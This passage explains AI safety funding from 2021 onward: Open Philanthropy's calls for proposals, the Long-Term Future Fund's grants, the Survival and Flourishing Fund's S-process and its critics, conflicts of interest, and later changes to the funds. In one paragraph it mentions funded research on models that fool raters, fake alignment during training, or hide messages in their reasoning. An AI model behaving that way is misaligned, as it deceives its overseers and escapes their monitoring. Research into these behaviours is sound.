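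Theorists had a stronger complaint, because Steinhardt's direction excluded theorems and the other three mostly asked for experiments or tools. A footnote in the draft acknowledged that approaches that did not rely on human feedback might exist, but said they were not the focus. MIRI's mathematical work, which the Cambridge course covered in week 6, would have been hard to fit into any of the four directions. Open Philanthropy could still support such work through other grants, and the "Other" category shows that it did not apply its list strictly.

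A funder that calls for proposals can also end up paying academics to describe their existing work in new words. Evans noted that truthfulness was close to what language researchers already studied as "factuality", so a professor in that area could have applied without changing direction much. One commenter on the August draft had spent that morning writing up an idea they had been considering for some time, because it seemed to fit the directions on interpretability or truthful AI. A funder may want this if the idea is good and would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy tried to screen out weak connections by promising to critically examine each applicant's account of how the project would reduce risk. But the public lists give only names and institutions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the recipients changed their research.

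### Results and the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy later gave more money to some recipients of grants under the call. It gave Northeastern University $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research on interpreting large language models. According to the Longterm Wiki, it also gave $250,000 towards Liang's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which runs many tests of models' abilities, safety and fairness. A second grant shows that the funder was satisfied with the first, but not that the research made AI safer or that the recipient would not have done it anyway. The directions also reached people who never received a grant. For example, a 2022 advertisement for a Redwood interpretability programme and a beginner's guide to the subject both link to Olah's text.

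In 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a much larger call, the *Request for Proposals*, which covered 21 research areas. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Open Philanthropy also published an accompanying guide that described about a hundred example projects. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund single projects, a professor's new laboratory or a new research organisation. As in the 2021 draft, indirect costs, such as a university's administration charge, could not exceed 10% of a project's direct costs.

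Several of the 2021 concerns remained, including models that fool their human raters and methods for understanding what happens inside a network. Others had become more specific. Researchers could now apply to study whether a language model pretends to share its developers' goals during training, or whether it hides messages in its written reasoning. Theory also had a clearer place, with an area on why models generalise well or badly. But Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual research and for entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people, even though it thought the existing approaches might all fail. It also admitted that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew well. This supports the old worry about a funder choosing topics, since its staff may find unfamiliar ideas the hardest to judge.

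Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The new name reflected its plan to work with many more donors. Outside donors had given more than $100 million through it in 2024, and more than twice that by the time of the announcement. It turned its programme areas into funds that other people could pay into, and credited its early grantees with "field-defining work" in alignment, control and governance (Coefficient Giving, 2025). More donors would make AI safety less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz's money, but the same staff still choose the grants made from shared funds. Coefficient Giving also offers donors lists of possible grants to choose from themselves.

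## The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Open Philanthropy had staff to investigate grants, but donors without such staff had to rely on someone else's judgement. In 2021 they could give to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where a few managers judged applications for all contributors. Jaan Tallinn and two smaller donors also gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Under its method, the S-process, several advisers each get a share of the money and can disagree about where it should go.

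### Grants from a pooled fund

By the spring of 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund had three regular managers, Asya Bergal (the chair), Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka, and three guest managers, including Evan Hubinger. The fund's *May 2021* report lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795, counted from November 2020. Fifteen of them, worth just over $1 million, were for work on AI. Most of the others were for pandemics, forecasting, law or student programmes. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists another $982,469 to 18 grantees. Their *December 2021* covers the rest of the year and lists $2,081,577 to 34 grantees, although its heading gives a total $42,000 higher. The grants in the three reports total about $4.7 million, compared with $1.4 million in all of 2020.

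In mid-2021 the managers replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications. They also let grantees opt out of public reports, which helped applicants who disliked publicity but made grants harder for outsiders to check. In the last period the managers accepted 54% of applications, excluding those they rejected without a full review, so the overall acceptance rate was lower.

Adam Shimi received $60,000 to spend a year moving from theoretical computer science into alignment research. Gleave usually set a high bar for independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. But Shimi already had a doctorate, wanted a job at an organisation eventually, and had about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger. Gleave especially liked Shimi's review of the literature on what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and thought researchers had too little incentive to write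 such reviews. His main concern was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations.

The LTFF also gave David Krueger $200,000 for a new AI safety lab at Cambridge. Gleave thought CHAI was then the only university lab with enough people working on technical safety, and he estimated that training in such a lab would save a student six months to a year of catching up after graduation. A university lab could also recruit students with no connection to effective altruism. The lab would matter less if the shortage of mentors eased, but Gleave thought its short-term effects alone were just enough to justify the grant.

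Gleave also estimated that topping up a doctoral student's stipend by $20,000 a year might free two to eight hours a week for research, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time but leaned against paying $200, so the case for such a grant depended on a guess about how many hours it would free. He also suspected that the fund's grants for starting a doctorate had mostly let people start sooner, without changing their careers in the long run.

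Some decisions rested on much less information. Habryka supported $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to work as an apprentice to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He knew little about Eziz, but he thought highly of Wentworth's research and wanted more people to work on it.

### How the S-process divides the money

The S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation") doesn't require its advisers, called recommenders, to agree. For the second round of 2021, Tallinn chose six recommenders, partly at random and partly to get a mix of views and of new and returning people. They read the applications, declared conflicts of interest, questioned some of the applicants, and discussed their disagreements in a series of meetings.

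For each applicant, each recommender enters how much good the first dollar would do (the first-dollar value), the point beyond which more money would do no good (the last useful dollar), and the shape of the curve between them. An imaginary applicant called "hold" stands for keeping money back for a later round. The recommenders can revise their numbers until the end of the third main meeting. Donors rate the recommenders in the same way, with a curve for each.

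The software then hands out $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender whom the donor values most at that point, and from there to the applicant whom the recommender values most. The software lowers the values to reflect the payment and repeats the step until the money runs out. The default curve is a straight line. If an applicant has a first-dollar value of *v* and a last useful dollar of *L*, and has already received *x*, then

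$$\text{value of the next dollar} = v\left(1-\frac{x}{L}\right).$$

Suppose a recommender has $150,000 and gives charities P and Q the same first-dollar value, 10. P can use $100,000 and Q can use $300,000. The software always pays the charity with the higher current value, so the two values fall together. If P has received *p* thousand dollars and Q has received *q* thousand, then

$$10\left(1-\frac{p}{100}\right)=10\left(1-\frac{q}{300}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad q=3p.$$

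P gets $37,500 and Q gets $112,500, to within $1,000. Q gets three times as much because it asked for more, although the recommender thought the first dollar equally useful to both. If P had persuaded the recommender that it too could use $300,000, each charity would have received $75,000.

A second recommender, also with $150,000, sees value only in charity R. This recommender values the first dollar to R at 6, considers money useful to R up to $200,000, and values each dollar held back at 3. The value of giving to R falls to 3 once it has $100,000, so R gets $100,000 and the donor keeps $50,000. The first recommender saw no value in R, but this does not reduce R's grant.

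The software cannot compare the second recommender's 6 with the first one's 10. Multiplying all of one person's values by ten would change nothing, because the values matter only relative to that person's other options.

Recommenders do affect one another when they like the same charity. If someone else had already given P $50,000, the first recommender would start by valuing P at 5, and the whole $150,000 would go to Q. This gives recommenders a reason to leave a popular charity to others and save their share for something nobody else will fund.

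### What the two rounds paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives totals of $9.756 million and $9.609 million for the two rounds of 2021, up from about $5.4 million in the two rounds of 2020. Tallinn provided about 95% of the 2021 money. The rest came from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and the Casey and Family Foundation.

The largest grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) were $1,207,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and $1,055,000 to LessWrong. Krueger's lab received $1 million. The largest grant in the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), which covered the second round, was $1,417,000 to the LTFF. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how future technology might cause suffering on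 a vast scale, received $1,218,000. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a global catastrophe, received $979,000.

About $5 million of the $19.4 million went to AI researchers or to organisations that worked mainly on AI. At least $3 million went to work outside AI, including $1.15 million to ALLFED over the two rounds, $698,000 to New Science, which aims to reform scientific research, and $103,000 to a foundation that works on preserving people after death. More than half of the money went to organisations with several purposes or to funds that passed it on. This division is rough, because most of the grants were general support and the lists don't describe how the recipients would use the money.

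The first list may also leave out some grants. Any recommender in that round could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. A donor could still make a vetoed grant, but it would not appear on the list. In the second round the recommenders agreed unanimously to give up this power. Some had felt that if they could veto a grant and did not, people would take it as approval.

### Mowshowitz's criticisms

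Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and one of the second round's recommenders, published a long account of the round soon afterwards. He thought the other recommenders had taken the work seriously and tried to reach the right answers instead of gaming the system for their favourites. He also liked having to put a number on each judgement. But he thought the round had too much money for the organisations the recommenders knew about. Any one recommender, allocating the whole sum alone, would have handed back a substantial part of it, and the group nearly spent it all only because it combined everyone's choices.

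Mowshowitz thought this turned the round into a pass-or-fail test. An applicant needed one recommender to think it was better than nothing, and after that the size of the grant depended heavily on how much money the applicant could plausibly claim to use. He therefore advised applicants to ask for a lot. He worried that organisations would expand beyond what they could do well, because a group that saved its money might find it harder to raise more. The recommenders told some grantees that they did not need to hurry to spend the money, but Mowshowitz did not know whether that would help.

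In the spring of the same year, the LTFF's managers applied to SFF for between $1 million and $1.5 million and received $675,000. Large donors can run short of known organisations to fund while individuals still lack money, because large donors cannot easily find or assess individuals. SFF's grants to the LTFF moved some of the surplus to managers who could.

Mowshowitz also thought the process favoured insiders. Insiders knew to apply and how to describe their work, and the recommenders could ask mutual acquaintances about them. Assessing a stranger took hours the recommenders did not have, so they often relied on impressions they already held, and some six- and seven-figure grants received remarkably little investigation. He calculated that most of the money went to organisations with an explicit effective altruism label. This alone does not show bias, because such organisations may also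 have made up much of the applicant pool, but the time pressure he described could lead to bias. Mowshowitz, who did not consider himself an effective altruist, persuaded one outside programme, Emergent Ventures India, to apply, and it received $115,000.

Some readers objected to Mowshowitz's tone. One found it hard to see how effective altruism could be both deeply wrong and unusually good, and thought such strong language would bias readers. Mowshowitz replied that an organisation can be exceptional and still make serious mistakes.

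A more specific complaint was that ALLFED had averaged several estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war without lowering the high ones to account for the decades without one. ALLFED replied that the study it relied on had already made this adjustment, and that repeating it would count the same evidence twice. Mowshowitz thought ALLFED's calculation was wrong, but his own still showed plenty of benefit from its work. He believed the dispute had cost ALLFED a substantial amount.

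A more basic problem was that the software treated harmful projects the same as useless ones. The recommender who saw no value in R might have thought it dangerous, and R would still have received its $100,000. The others could argue against a grant, or in an extreme case issue an ultimatum, but one determined supporter was normally enough to get a project funded. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see. He also suggested first funding any project that most recommenders would have funded on their own, then dividing up the remaining money, and he wanted assistants to investigate every applicant in advance. One reader had hoped for some time that SFF and EA Funds would try using assistants this way, because there were too few people to assess grants.

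### People with several roles

Bergal chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, where she helped run the call for alignment proposals. She warned applicants that a grant or rejection from one funder did not indicate what the other would decide. Hubinger worked at MIRI, had led a group in the Cambridge course and mentored the first MATS scholars. Habryka managed LTFF grants and ran LessWrong and its parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. He was also a recommender in both SFF rounds, which gave $2,092,000 to the LTFF and $1,935,000 to LessWrong and Lightcone.

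Other recipients were also close to the process. Katja Grace, a recommender in the first round, led AI Impacts, which received $303,000 in that round. Andrew Critch, who helped develop the S-process, received $898,000 for his work at CHAI.

In the second round, recommenders declared their conflicts and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or give the applicant money. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself on Lightcone and thought this cost Lightcone a decent amount, since he would have funded it. SFF did not publish which recommenders recused themselves from which decisions, so outsiders cannot check how it applied the rule to Habryka. A recused recommender also keeps some influence, because the remaining recommenders still know and trust their colleague.

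The LTFF published some of its recusals. Hubinger took no part in the vote or final discussion on Shimi's first grant because he was mentoring Shimi. According to the December report, however, Hubinger was the fund manager who evaluated a further grant of $17,355 to Shimi. Bergal and colleagues include no recusal note for that grant and do not say whether the mentoring had ended.

The field had only a few hundred people, so a rule excluding everyone with a connection would have kept out many of those best able to judge the work. Overlapping roles also helped funders avoid paying for the same thing twice. But an applicant whom one manager disliked could be judged by the same person at another funder, so applicants could get fewer independent opinions than there were funders.

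### Why the totals cannot be added

Adding the LTFF's $4.7 million to SFF's $19.4 million gives $24.1 million, but this double-counts money that the LTFF received from SFF and passed on. Subtracting the $2,092,000 that SFF recommended for the LTFF leaves about $22 million. This figure still mixes years, because the LTFF's first report begins in November 2020 and the fund probably spent most of the $1,417,000 from SFF's second round during 2022. SFF also gave $699,000 to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes its own grants.

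The same problem affects the total for a single grantee, Krueger's lab. The LTFF arranged to get back the first $120,000 of anything SFF gave Krueger. If that repayment came out of SFF's $1 million, the lab received $1.08 million from the two funders, although their lists add up to $1.2 million.

Other donors paid for all or part of some grants. The LTFF originally listed $572,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risks, but another donor paid $372,000 of it. The December report also describes two grants that private donors paid for, $50,000 to Wentworth and $60,000 to Peter Hartree, a former 80,000 Hours employee. The managers left both out of their total.

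These problems make it hard to compare 2021 with 2017, when the whole field received $9 million according to Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding. SFF's direct grants for AI in 2021 come to more than half that amount. Open Philanthropy gave far more, but part of that money, including most of the CHAI grant, was for later years. A sound estimate for 2021 would count each dollar once, when the final recipient spent it, and would include only the work on AI. The public lists are not detailed enough for that.

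### The two funds in 2026

EA Funds is closing the LTFF and spending its remaining money. When the LTFF began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but several funders now make many, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and will make quick, early grants, mainly for technical AI safety and governance. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it will support projects on pandemics and nuclear weapons only if they also concern AI, so its scope is narrower than the LTFF's.

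SFF still uses the S-process, on a larger scale. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the 2025 total at $34.92 million, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Mowshowitz among the twelve recommenders. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million of Tallinn's money, with separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

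Habryka's organisation has since built another platform, Lightcone Commons, from its work on the S-process. According to *The commons without the tragedy*, the platform offers evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate to them. Mowshowitz thought recommenders had too little time, and this payment might let evaluators spend more. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that have not applied. When several donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round, so they have less to gain by waiting for someone else to pay.
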